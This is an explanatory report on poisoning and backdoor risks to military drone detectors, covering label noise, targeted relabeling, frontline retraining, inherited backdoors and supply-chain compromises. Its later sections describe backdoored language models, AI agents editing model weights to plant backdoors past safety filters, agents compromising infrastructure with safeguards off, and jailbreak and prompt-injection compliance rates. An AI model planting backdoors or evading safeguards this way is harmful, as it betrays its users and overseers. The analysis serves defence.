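Object detectors cope well with some kinds of labeling error. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) used 28,036 aerial images, a fair stand-in for drone footage because the average object was under 13 pixels across. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that averages a detector's performance over all classes. Removing labels from 60% of the objects, or adding false boxes at the same rate, lowered mAP by less than 2 points.

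Wrong classes did more damage. When Zhu and colleagues gave 40% of the objects a random wrong class, one detector's mAP fell from 17.0 to 14.1 and another's from 15.8 to 13.7. The second detector's score for ordinary vehicles fell only from 24.5 to 24.2, but its score for swimming pools, a rare class, dropped from 4.7 to zero. The first detector kept most of its ability to find pools, so wrong labels don't always ruin detection of rare classes.

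Randomly shifting and resizing every box by up to 30% did even more damage, cutting mAP nearly in half. A saboteur could therefore degrade a model by drawing inaccurate boxes while naming every vehicle correctly, so a developer should check how closely two annotators' boxes overlap and whether their class names match.

Tolerance of mislabeling varies a lot between datasets. In *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection* (2025), mislabeling 20% of the objects in a small part of a public driving dataset cut mean average precision from 47.2 to 35.9. Automatic correction raised it to 42.6.

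Fu and colleagues tested the effect of label errors using MSTAR radar images of ten vehicle types. The models only had to name the vehicle. With 20% of labels changed at random, an ordinary network was right 86.4% of the time. When the errors were confined to similar-looking vehicles, such as the T-62 and T-72 tanks, accuracy was 94.5% at a 20% error rate, 84.8% at 30% and 76.9% at 40%.

Software that filters out suspicious labels can increase the harm from lookalike errors. DivideMix, one method that Fu and colleagues tested, treats labels that are hard for the network to learn as probably wrong. With 20% random errors it raised accuracy from 86.4% to 97.0%, but with 20% lookalike errors it lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 86.8%. If a saboteur swapped the labels of similar vehicles, the errors would look like honest mistakes, and a filter might discard the wrong images.

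### Relabeling one class

An adversary who cares about only one type of vehicle can concentrate the false labels on that type. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) changed 48 labels from "truck" to "car" in a set of about 9,600 sound recordings of traffic. That was 0.5% of the recordings but about 26% of the truck recordings used for training. The resulting model classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

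Those figures are not quite consistent. Trucks were 2.7% of the recordings, so if the original model recognised most of them, misclassifying nearly all of them should have cut overall accuracy by around two points. Dahme also reports changing 192 truck labels in another test, although the training set had only about 182 trucks. The model was also small, and cars outnumbered trucks by about 30 to 1. The much milder losses on MSTAR at similar error rates are probably a better guide to the effect on balanced classes.

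Dahme's argument about detection is sound, however. If a class makes up a share β of the test set, destroying the model's accuracy on that class can lower overall accuracy by at most β. Suppose again that only 150 of the example detector's 20,000 images show a certain missile launcher. If the test set has the same mix, a model that fails on every launcher loses at most 0.75 points of accuracy. The loss is easier to see in mAP, which weights every class equally. If ten classes each score 60 and one falls to zero, the average drops to 54.

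Liezenga and colleagues expect extensive testing to reveal a detector that fails on a whole class, but it will only do so if the test labels are correct. If the same compromised annotators label the test images, they can call those launchers trucks again, and the test will count the model's errors as correct answers. The developer should have a different group label the test set.

Like the umbrella attack in *CIS-BA*, an attack called FLIP plants a backdoor by changing only labels, and it calculates which ones to change. Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced it in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, using a standard set of 50,000 small photos. Changing 3% of the labels made the model misclassify 99.7% of test images carrying a faint pattern. When the trigger was a small corner patch, the attack succeeded on only 32.4% of images, compared with 99.9% in the original study.

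FLIP requires access to the training images and control over particular labels. In one version, 1,297 of the 1,500 label changes were to images of trucks, about a quarter of the trucks in the set, and most of those changes relabeled them as deer. A second annotator would notice that quickly. In another version, most of the changes relabeled dogs as cats, which could pass for honest mistakes.

For the dog and cat version, Dey and Islam looked for images whose labels differed from those of similar images. When they measured similarity with the model trained on the false labels, the check ranked a false label as more suspicious than a correct one only 54.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With a public model that had not been trained on those labels, the figure was 96.7%. A related check removed the truck and deer backdoor after deleting 6% of the images, but about a quarter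 of the attack survived on three harder pairs of classes. Military vehicles may be harder still, because a public model trained on ordinary photos may not distinguish one armoured vehicle from another.

### Microsoft's engineers in China

Security clearances help only if the people who hold them do the work or can judge it. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. This is a well-documented example of a military customer losing track of who had access, although it involved cloud maintenance rather than labeling.

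The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore had "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, supervise foreign engineers. Many escorts lacked the skill to do this. Some were former soldiers with little coding experience who earned barely more than the minimum wage, and one told ProPublica that they "really can't tell" whether an engineer's work is malicious.

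The arrangement lasted nearly a decade, partly because the paperwork was vague. ProPublica found that in a 125-page security plan submitted in February 2025, Microsoft said screened staff would escort "non-screened personnel" but did not say that some of those personnel were foreigners working abroad. Microsoft also left out that a staffing company might employ the escorts. The Pentagon's IT agency accepted the plan. Microsoft paid the outside assessor, Kratos, which denies that this influenced its work. John Sherman, a former Pentagon chief information officer who hadn't known about the escorts, called the situation a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

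Microsoft stopped using the China-based engineers after the first report. In August 2025 the Pentagon began investigating whether they had "put anything in the code that we didn't know about", according to ProPublica. The reporting shows that these systems were exposed but describes no tampering. The Pentagon has since banned the practice and required vendors to record maintenance by foreign engineers. ProPublica reported that a December 2025 law also bars people based in China from these systems.

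A customer buying data labeling could make the same mistake by checking the main contractor's staff but not asking who works for its subcontractors. A cleared reviewer who can't tell a T-62 from a T-72 in a radar image would have the same problem as the escorts.

### Double labeling

Suppose the example detector's contractor has 20 annotators, four of whom work for the adversary, and each image goes to two different annotators at random. The chance that both are compromised is

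4/20 × 3/19 ≈ 3.2%

or about 632 of the 20,000 images. On another 33.7%, or 6,737 images, only one of the two is compromised, so a false label should cause a disagreement.

This is a strong defence against targeted relabeling. Only about five of the 150 launchers would go to two compromised annotators, which is probably too few to make the detector fail on launchers. It is also strong against backdoors that depend on relabeling particular scenes, like the umbrella attack in *CIS-BA*. To get 180 false labels through, the adversary would need about 5,700 suitable images in the dataset. The defence also hinders FLIP, which requires changing the specific labels it has calculated, because the adversary can't choose which 632 images the compromised pairs receive.

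The attempt would also show up in disagreements between annotators. Each annotator labels 2,000 images, including about 15 launchers. One who labels every launcher a truck would disagree with a partner on about 13 of them, compared with about three for an honest annotator, plus a few ordinary mistakes. If honest annotators agree 95% of the time, overall agreement would fall only to 94.8%, but agreement on launchers would fall to about 63%. By contrast, if the four chose labels at random from ten classes, overall agreement would fall to about 64%.

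Much depends on who settles disagreements between annotators. The table assumes that compromised annotators always give the same false label and everyone else answers correctly.

| What the adversary controls | False labels possible, out of 20,000 | Launchers affected, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Four annotators, with a trusted expert settling disputes | 632 | 5 |
| Four annotators, with a randomly chosen third annotator settling disputes | 1,754 | 13 |
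| Four annotators and the supervisor who settles disputes | 7,368 | 55 |
| Four annotators and the supervisor who assigns images | 4,000 | 150 |
| The written instructions or the label database | 20,000 | 150 |

The 3.2% figure holds only if the adversary can't influence which annotators are paired and nothing else misleads both annotators in a pair. A supervisor who assigns the images can send every launcher image to a compromised pair. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) warns that annotators who work together can be especially damaging to methods that treat their mistakes as independent.

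Honest annotators can mislabel data if their shared instructions are wrong. Enabled Intelligence and the non-profit Melwood (2024) announced a joint training course for 100 annotators. Teaching everyone the same rules is sensible, but if a course or manual wrongly taught annotators to label a launcher under a tarpaulin as a truck, they would all make the same mistake and might even agree with each other more often.

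Shared software creates a similar problem. Suppose a tampered tool suggests "truck" for every launcher, and each annotator accepts the suggestion half the time. If they decide independently, both will accept it for about 38 of the 150 launchers, even though neither is compromised. The number will probably be higher, because the same blurred images are hard for everyone. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists tampered labeling tools and insiders with access to label fields as realistic ways to change labels without touching the images. Someone who edits the database after both annotators have finished does not change their agreement score.

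The developer can guard against these common causes by having an outside expert label a sample without seeing the contractor's instructions, suggestions or answers. The sample should come from the images labeled as trucks, since the missing launchers would be among them. If half of the 150 launchers were hidden among 4,000 real trucks, a random sample of about 160 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

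## Retraining on frontline data during a war

Before a war, the example detector's developer has time to label the original 20,000 images twice. Once the war starts, frontline units send 2,000 new images every week, and drone crews want the updated model within days. The new images make up half of the training data after ten weeks and 84% after a year. An adversary who can't get past the contractor's checks could wait and try to poison the weekly batches instead.

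### Why a model goes stale

The Avengers team's first models, trained on roadside video, became less useful when Russian forces left the north. According to CSIS, even a familiar tank looked different in drone video, which showed vehicles from other angles and at other sizes and resolutions.

Shelling also changes the landscape. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, Deborah Fairlamb, who invests in Ukrainian defence companies, calls the constant updating of data Ukraine's advantage. Western developers rely more on satellite images and mock-up targets. Equipment changes more slowly than the weekly cycle, with new battlefield technology arriving every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

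None of these accounts gives the rate at which a detector's accuracy falls. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that its detection system, which is trained on continuously updated data, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, which implies that even a recently updated model misses 30%.

### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ritters (2026) reported in *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* that Ukraine has more than two million hours (228 years) of combat drone footage and adds over five terabytes a day. The ministry's detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit, gathers feeds from over 15,000 frontline drone crews, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. People can watch only a small part of this footage, so software has to choose much of what they see.

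In March 2026 Ukraine's government opened its frontline data to Ukrainian companies and foreign partners, as the Ministry of Defence described in *Ukraine is the first country in the world*. The main platform, Avengers Labs, is built around the Avengers team's 5 million annotated frames. Developers submit training and validation code for the platform to run, but they can't copy or extract the footage, as the ministry's inspector general explained in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*.

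Britain invited up to a dozen companies to apply for access in September 2026 to Avengers Labs, Ukraine's AI training platform for drone technology (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Denmark signed a letter of intent in November (Singsit, 2026, *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access*). Ukraine plans to merge the platform with Brave1 Dataroom, where more than 130 companies have built over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*).

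This arrangement protects secrets well, but it probably limits how thoroughly a company can look for bad images, so the company depends on the ministry to do it. The ministry rejects applicants with Russian owners, managers or businesses, which controls who uses the data but doesn't affect what the cameras recorded. Outside firms audit the platform's security every year, but an audit can't cover footage that arrives afterward. The ministry mentions no check for poisoned footage in its announcements, though it might have reasons to keep one quiet.

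Russia faces the same risk. Its defence ministry gives drone developers access to combat data, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*. Russian firms with both civilian and military customers continuously retrain their models, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

### A week in the life of the example detector

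The developer has seven days to turn new footage into a working model. The following account is inferred from how such systems work, because the Ukrainian sources don't describe their weekly routine in this much detail.

When footage first arrives, a developer with enough time could ask which drone recorded each image, where and when, and compare the answers with flight logs. Skipping this check helps an adversary who has stolen a unit's upload account or captured its control station, because false footage would look like any other delivery. Many cheap drones still send analog video, which has no digital signature to prove which transmitter sent it.

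A captured drone is an unsafe source of training data even after its owners recover it, because someone may have altered its memory card. Capture can also help an adversary check whether a model has learned a trigger. They normally can't tell, but they may be able to test the trigger on a drone shot down two weeks later. According to CSIS, Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software, and the VGI-9 targeting system requires a PIN before each mission. These measures protect against copying and reuse, and they should also make it harder to test a trigger on a captured drone.

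Jamming can distort the dataset even if no image is altered. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of roughly 200 to 300 metres. If video breaks up within that range, the developer gets fewer clear images of the best-protected vehicles, and a few tainted images make up a larger share of those that remain. Filtering out noisy frames makes the shortage worse.

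Filtering also removes near-duplicates, which limits how much a single staged scene can contribute. The fastest way to find frames worth labeling is to run the current detector and keep those in which it detects a vehicle. This discards every frame in which it missed the only vehicle, so the developer never learns about the miss. This most benefits an adversary whose camouflage or backdoor already works.

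Automation saves the most time in labeling. The Avengers team built models to help its annotators because no product available in 2022 could classify Russian equipment in drone footage. For the example detector, the obvious choice for suggesting labels is last week's version. Annotators in a hurry will accept most of its suggestions, so its mistakes become training labels for the next version.

Automatic labels can even preserve a backdoor through retraining. If a backdoor hides 90% of the vehicles that carry a certain marking, and 50 images in this week's batch each show one, the detector leaves 45 of those vehicles without a box. If people correct only one image in ten, about 40 remain unlabeled, and the next version learns to treat marked vehicles as background. Clean training tends to weaken a backdoor, but here the adversary can renew it by driving marked vehicles past Ukrainian cameras.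 Taking the suggested labels from a separate model that never trained on frontline images would prevent this renewal.

The quickest way to retrain is to start from last week's parameters and use only the new batch. This gives tainted images a much larger share of the data, as the earlier comparison of 1% with 0.09% showed. It also makes mistakes hard to undo, because deleting a bad batch from storage doesn't change parameters already trained on it. A developer who starts again from the pretrained model each week can leave the bad batch out, but must also remove any labels suggested by a tainted version of the model.

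The easiest test images to use are a random sample of the same week's batch. They have the same locations, markings and labeling errors as the training images, so a model that repeats a false label scores higher. A rushed tester may also check only the overall score, which barely changes when the model fails on rare launchers.

The last step is releasing the update. Sending it to every drone at once is simple and gets the benefit to every crew immediately, but it also gives every unit any blind spot the update contains.

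### Sharing data and updates with allies

Tainted images in the shared Avengers Labs collection could create the same blind spot in models from many companies in several countries. Britain is considering using the data for decision support and target identification (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

Two companies that train on the same platform would also find it harder to test a suspicious marking, since neither could use the other's model as an independent check. Each partner should therefore keep at least one comparison model trained on separate footage, even if it is less accurate.

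Livingstone reported that Ukraine anonymizes the data and releases it after a delay to protect its soldiers. The delay may also help against poisoning, because it gives people time to discover that a unit had lost its control station or that a column of tanks was fake. Allies who receive finished updates straight from the front do not get that benefit.

### What a spot check catches

Suppose 20 of the week's 2,000 images are tainted and inspectors check 200 at random. If they check a share s of the images and recognise a tainted one with probability d, the chance that all k tainted images escape is about

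(1 − s × d)ᵏ

When inspectors check 10% of the images (s = 0.1) and 20 are tainted (k = 20), the chance that all 20 escape is 12% if inspectors recognise every tainted image they see and 36% if they recognise half. The table shows this chance for larger samples and less obvious images.

| Images checked | Inspectors recognise all | Recognise half | Recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
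| 500 | 0.3% | 7% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 36% |
| 2,000 | 0% | Under 0.1% | 12% |

Checking all 2,000 images at a minute each would take 33 hours, or about half a day for eight people. For a batch this small, recognizing the poisoned images is harder than finding the labor to check them. Reviewers can easily spot a truck with a false label, but a correctly labeled truck in a staged scene may look normal. For staged images like this, the right-hand column is more realistic, though it may still be too optimistic.

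The calculation also assumes that inspectors have a separate chance of recognising each poisoned image. If all 20 use the same trick, and there is a 50% chance that the inspectors know it, a check of 200 images misses all of them 56% of the time instead of 36%. Checking more images doesn't help if the inspectors don't know the trick.

Spreading the images over several weeks gives the adversary no advantage, because k is the total across all weeks. At 20 a week, an adversary submits 80 in four weeks. Inspectors who check 10% of each batch and recognise half of the tainted images they see would miss all 80 less than 2% of the time. Inspectors who recognise only one in ten would miss all 80 about 45% of the time.

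If 20 images in a batch of 2,000 are tainted, a random sample of 200 contains two of them on average, and removing only those two leaves 18 in the batch. A developer who finds a tainted image in a spot check therefore has to hold the whole batch and search the rest for the same marking, place or source.

### Five ways to slow an attack

Holding new data in quarantine for a week takes the most time. It helps only if people use the week to check the data, for example by comparing the images with later footage of the same place or asking units about missing equipment.

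Capping each source's share of the batch adds almost no delay. If 40 units send about 50 images each, a limit of 100 per unit stops a single stolen account from filling the batch. The cap does little against staged scenes, because many units may film the same vehicles, so the developer should also limit the number of images from one place or sighting. With rare equipment, the cap can discard the images that the developer needs most. For example, when a new launcher appears, all the footage may come from one crew.

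A developer can test a retrained model in hours against a fixed trusted set, a collection of images with carefully confirmed labels that is never used for training. Like any ordinary test, it will miss a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't include. The set also becomes outdated as the battlefield changes. Images added to it need stronger evidence than ordinary training images, such as a vehicle that troops have captured or inspected as a wreck. Otherwise an adversary could get tainted images into the test as well.

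The developer can also run the old and new versions on the same recent footage and have a person review the cases where they disagree. This takes little work and focuses the review on what the update changed. But if the old version already has the backdoor, both versions may miss the same vehicles, and the comparison would not flag them.

In a staged release, perhaps one drone in ten gets the update for the first three days. If the whole fleet would encounter five marked vehicles a day, the test group would meet an average of 1.5 in three days, with a 22% chance of meeting none. Its crews might not notice a miss, so the developer needs to review their recordings. The rest of the fleet waits three days for the improvements but avoids the update if it turns out to be faulty, which leaves the developer fewer drones to restore to the previous version.

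### When the delay costs more than the risk

The harm from delaying retraining depends on how fast the model goes out of date. Suppose the drones fly over 1,000 enemy vehicles a week, and the detector finds 2 percentage points fewer for each week that its training data gets older. Quarantining all new data for a week would then make the detector miss about 20 more vehicles a week, or 1,040 a year. A backdoor that hid 100 vehicles a week for four weeks before anyone noticed would hide 400. The quarantine would have to prevent more than two such attacks a year to be worthwhile.

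If the detector lost only half a point a week, the delay would make it miss 260 more vehicles a year, and preventing one attack would justify it. The developer can measure the real rate by testing versions from one, two and four weeks ago on the latest footage with trusted labels. Counting vehicles equally is a simplification, because a backdoor that hid a few air-defence launchers on the first morning of an offensive could do more harm than missing trucks for a year.

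The case for accepting the risk of poisoned frontline data is fairly strong for a small reconnaissance drone. New decoys and camouflage do appear, but no poisoned military model has been confirmed. Frequent updates may also weaken a backdoor if the new labels are sound. Ukrainian operators still decide whether to attack, so they can reject a false detection. They are less protected against a missed vehicle, because no box on the screen draws their attention to it. The case is weaker for drones that find and attack targets on their own, and for allies who aren't fighting and could hold the data for months without losing much.

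The developer can delay some images less than others. If battlefield technology changes every few months, most weekly batches contain little that is urgent, and holding them for a week should do less harm than average. Images of a new vehicle or camouflage pattern could go through faster, with a person checking every one. An adversary might paint vehicles in a new pattern to get them into that faster group, so those images need the most experienced inspectors.

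## Backdoors inherited from pretrained models and open-source software

Every weekly version of the example detector descends from a pretrained model that someone outside the company published. If that model contains a backdoor, all the later versions could inherit it, however carefully the developer checks the frontline images.

### Why defence developers start from public models

A pretrained detector already recognises edges, textures, wheels and many whole objects, so a developer needs far fewer military images to adapt it. The TNO team adapted one with 1,456. Larger general-purpose models similarly reduce the data needed for intelligence work, and companies have been keen to sell them to armed forces. In Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that some firms were proposing models pretrained on commercial data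 rather than models trained purely on military data. Khlaaf and two co-authors warned that adversaries could manipulate the public data used to train them. Jane Rathbun, then the US Navy's chief information officer, had described such models as "not recommended for operational use cases."

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, that users often download a version of a model that someone else has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model, rather than the original release. They cite a 2023 demonstration in which the company Mithril Security altered a language model to state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. The altered model still performed normally on standard tests.

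### How a backdoor gets through fine-tuning

Because clean images don't contain the trigger, whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning depends on the side effects of learning the new task. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) expresses this as an approximation. Let g be the gradient of the loss on clean data, meaning the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest. A training step moves the parameters the opposite way, by an amount that the learning rate η controls. Let B be the backdoor loss, which is low when the backdoor works well, and let b be its gradient. Then

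B after the step ≈ B before the step − η (g · b)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product g · b is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If the product is negative, clean training weakens the backdoor, and if the product is close to zero, the backdoor changes little. A backdoor that the model has learned well starts with a lower B, so it can survive more weakening.

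*Backdoor4Good* (2026), which tested beneficial uses of backdoor techniques in language models, found that implanted behaviours often survived fine-tuning on similar instructions but could fade when the new data was computer code. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes an attack designed to align the two gradients. The attack kept 99% to 100% of its effect through fine-tuning on programming and mathematics.

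In one test from the same study, on a small model, the researchers updated every parameter and left out all data from the original task. The attack success rate fell to 67%, but accuracy on the original task also fell to 81%. Mixing in clean examples of the original task raised accuracy to 88% and brought the attack success rate back to 100%. Methods that stop a model from forgetting its old skills may therefore also preserve an old backdoor.

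In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on an image model that assigns one label to each picture. They planted each backdoor using one large public photo collection, then fine-tuned the model on clean images from five other collections with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across the five collections.

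| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.2–99.8% | 4.5–63.6% |
| Blended | 98.8–100% | 28.7–86.2% |
| BadCLIP | 98.5–100% | 74.2–98.1% |
| Dormant Backdoor | 0.1–0.6% | 99.2–99.7% |

Fine-tuning on clean data greatly weakened BadNets, the simplest attack, on some datasets, but it never removed the backdoor completely. A developer who used it to remove backdoors would get very different results depending on the attack and the fine-tuning data.

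The T-shirt experiment by Ma and colleagues is still the closest evidence for the example detector. Its trigger was a real object, which usually worked even after such an adaptation, whereas the attacks in the table used edited images.

### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Dormant Backdoor behaves differently from the other three attacks because its designers planned for the fine-tuning. They simulated a buyer's training on public photographs and searched for starting parameters from which ordinary training would lead toward the backdoor, in effect making g · b positive. They also trained the model to match a clean one closely before release, so a buyer who guessed the trigger and tried it on the downloaded model would see almost no effect.

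Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, tested a similar attack on aerial and satellite images, with the buyer fine-tuning every parameter. The adversary first trained the model on both the buyer's probable task and the backdoor, then suppressed the backdoor before release. On one architecture, the trigger made the model answer "parking lot" 0.01% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% of the time afterward. Before fine-tuning, the model classified 2% of clean aerial images correctly, about chance for 45 classes, so a buyer would have had to fine-tune it before testing it properly on this task.

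For this attack to work, the adversary must anticipate the buyer's task well enough to collect similar images. When the buyer used a different aerial dataset, the trigger changed the model's answer to "parking lot" on 87% of eligible images with one architecture, but only 49% and 40% with two others. An attack aimed at one set of digit images almost never worked when the buyer fine-tuned on another. The attack could also fail if the buyer's training data included most of the adversary's poisoned images with correct labels, but this would rarely protect an army that trains on its own secret footage.

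The two studies disagree about how much the adversary needs to know about the buyer's task. Li and colleagues say their attack needs no such knowledge, but the results in the table come from LoRA fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues tested four earlier attacks on the aerial images with every parameter updated, and these succeeded only 2% to 22% of the time. The LoRA results may therefore overstate the risk to a developer who fine-tunes the whole model. An adversary targeting military detectors could still anticipate the task fairly easily, since photographs of tanks are public.

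Both attacks added faint patterns to digital images, and both targeted models that give one label per image. Neither study shows that a marking on a real vehicle could activate a dormant backdoor in a detector.

Even so, the developer should fine-tune a trial copy of any candidate model before testing it. When the developer retrains weekly, starting from the pretrained model each time helps against bad frontline images but could reactivate an inherited backdoor every week. Continuing from last week's parameters might gradually remove the backdoor, or might strengthen it.

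Retraining a model can undo an apparently successful repair. In a fine-tuned model, Jin and colleagues removed neurons that were inactive on clean images, which cut the attack success rate from 87% to 20% but also cut accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further fine-tuning on clean data restored the accuracy but raised the attack success rate to 48%.

### Editing a finished model for under $100

An adversary can also change a model's parameters without training it. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 to edit five open-weight vision-language models this way. These models take both images and text as input. Three of them screen images for unsafe content, and two read text in images.

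The backdoors made the screening models classify unsafe images as safe 93% to 100% of the time, and made the text-reading models output a chosen string 78% to 100% of the time. Each completed attack cost under $30 in AI fees and changed less than 0.03% of the parameters. Performance on clean images changed by at most two percentage points. Anthropic's safety filters stopped only one of the runs.

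The trigger was a faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most four brightness levels. It would probably not survive a camera lens and a compressed video link, so the result matters more for military software that reads digital documents than for a drone's detector. The agents' skill at editing parameters could still help compromise a detector, but someone would have to test that with a physical trigger.

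Dabholkar and colleagues also compressed the edited models by lowering their numerical precision, as developers often do to fit a model onto a small chip. One screening model kept its backdoor at full strength. In most other cases, compression disabled the backdoor but also made the model fail on clean images, while the unedited versions still worked after compression. If a downloaded copy breaks when compressed and the official copy doesn't, the developer has good reason to distrust the download. They did not test whether the edits survive later fine-tuning.

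In the Microsoft study, Zeng and colleagues made even smaller edits, changing six or seven neurons that normally have little influence on a model's output. In one edited model, Nemotron-Terminal-8B, which operates a computer through typed commands, the backdoor produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The attack succeeded less often on another model, Qwen3.6-27B, although Zeng and colleagues call it equally vulnerable. Its success rate was 51% when they fitted the edit to 23 recorded sessions and 84% when they used about 2,400. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, generated the core idea in February 2026.

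These edits are easier to find than their size suggests. An AI agent that inspected only the parameters flagged every model edited in *TrojanMaxxing* and none of the clean ones. Microsoft's equivalent caught 91.4% of edited models but wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Comparing a suspect copy with the official release is even simpler, because these edits make large changes to a few parameters instead of the small changes to many parameters that ordinary fine-tuning makes.

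Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software company Semgrep, carried out a widely reported backdoor demonstration for under $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). It took about an hour, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). ThreatCluster's *Low cost data poisoning attacks compromise open weight AI models* adds that she used ten training examples and that the backdoor could let an attacker run code remotely.

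Ten poisoned examples is far fewer than the 50 to 1,000 that language models needed in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. One likely reason is that someone who publishes a tampered model controls the whole training run and can repeat the poisoned examples as often as necessary, which someone who only slips examples into another developer's dataset can't do.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a more selective backdoor. A researcher at the security company used LoRA fine-tuning to plant it in five open-weight models. When asked to edit a file in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the models inserted a potentially malicious change every time. They behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

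Getting a tampered copy of a model past a careful developer is harder than making one. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a hostile fine-tune produces a new file with a new hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents. A developer who compares a download's hash with that of the official release will notice a substituted copy. The check can't help if the official publisher planted the backdoor.

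### Backdoors, malicious files and compromised libraries

A backdoor in a model's parameters is different from ordinary malicious software that arrives alongside the model, though people often confuse the two. A tool that finds one will usually miss the other.

| Risk | What goes wrong | When it happens | What fine-tuning does to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the parameters | The model gives the adversary's chosen output | When the trigger appears | May weaken, preserve or activate it |
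| Malicious code in a model file | A program steals data or takes over the computer | When someone loads the file | Nothing, because the code has already run |
| Compromised software library | A program takes over the computer or interferes with training | When other software uses the library | Nothing |

Some model files use a Python format called pickle, which can include instructions that the computer carries out while loading the file. Other formats, such as safetensors, store only numbers and a description of them. Switching to one of these largely removes the risk of malicious code in the file, but a backdoor in the parameters remains because it consists of numbers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends ordinary malware scanning as the first line of defence against malicious code.

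Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* reports that the security company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or under 0.04%. This count does not measure how many models have backdoors in their parameters.

Datasets can carry malicious code too. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Hugging Face's account of a July 2026 breach in which a malicious dataset ran code on the company's systems. According to Zeng and colleagues, OpenAI reported that its AI agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure that month during internal security tests with some safeguards switched off. A developer who downloads only images and labels may still be exposed if the software that opens them can run code.

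The best-known compromised library is XZ Utils, which most Linux systems include. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent its volunteer maintainer useful improvements. Other accounts, probably false identities, pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor hidden in files that looked like test data. On some systems the remote login software loaded this library, so anyone with the right secret key could have run commands on the machine.

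Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long, traced the cause and published a warning on 29 March 2024. The compromised versions had reached test releases of several Linux distributions but not most production systems. No one has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

A slowdown alerted Freund, but the user of a backdoored model wouldn't get that clue. Changing a detector's parameters doesn't change the number of calculations it performs, so a backdoored detector can run as fast as a clean one.

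A case closer to the example detector came in December 2024, when attackers published four malicious releases of Ultralytics, a popular library for YOLO detectors, on the Python Package Index. The releases installed a cryptocurrency miner, but someone with the same access could have altered the training code or the trained parameters. Reinstalling a clean version of the library would stop further tampering, but it wouldn't repair models already trained with a compromised version.

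### Open-weight models from China

Many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Researchers credit China's embrace of open-weight releases with narrowing its gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The models' Chinese origin has led to a dispute over whether Western armed forces and their suppliers can safely use them.

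The clearest documented military use is in China. Reuters reported in 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used technology from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reuters had also reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an American open-weight model. In the Netherlands, TNO's experiments with military vehicles used YOLOv10, which researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing developed. TNO's work was research and not a fielded weapon, but it illustrates how choosing a Chinese model can be an ordinary decision, as few developers would think of a YOLO detector as Chinese.

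NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated several DeepSeek models in 2025. AI agents running on the most secure of them were 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they read. With a common technique for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These weaknesses are serious for a military user, but they are evidence of poor protection against manipulation, not of a hidden trigger.

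In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported the finding that most resembles a trigger. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time when the request contained no politically sensitive terms, and 27% of the time when told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of other subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive also affected the code.

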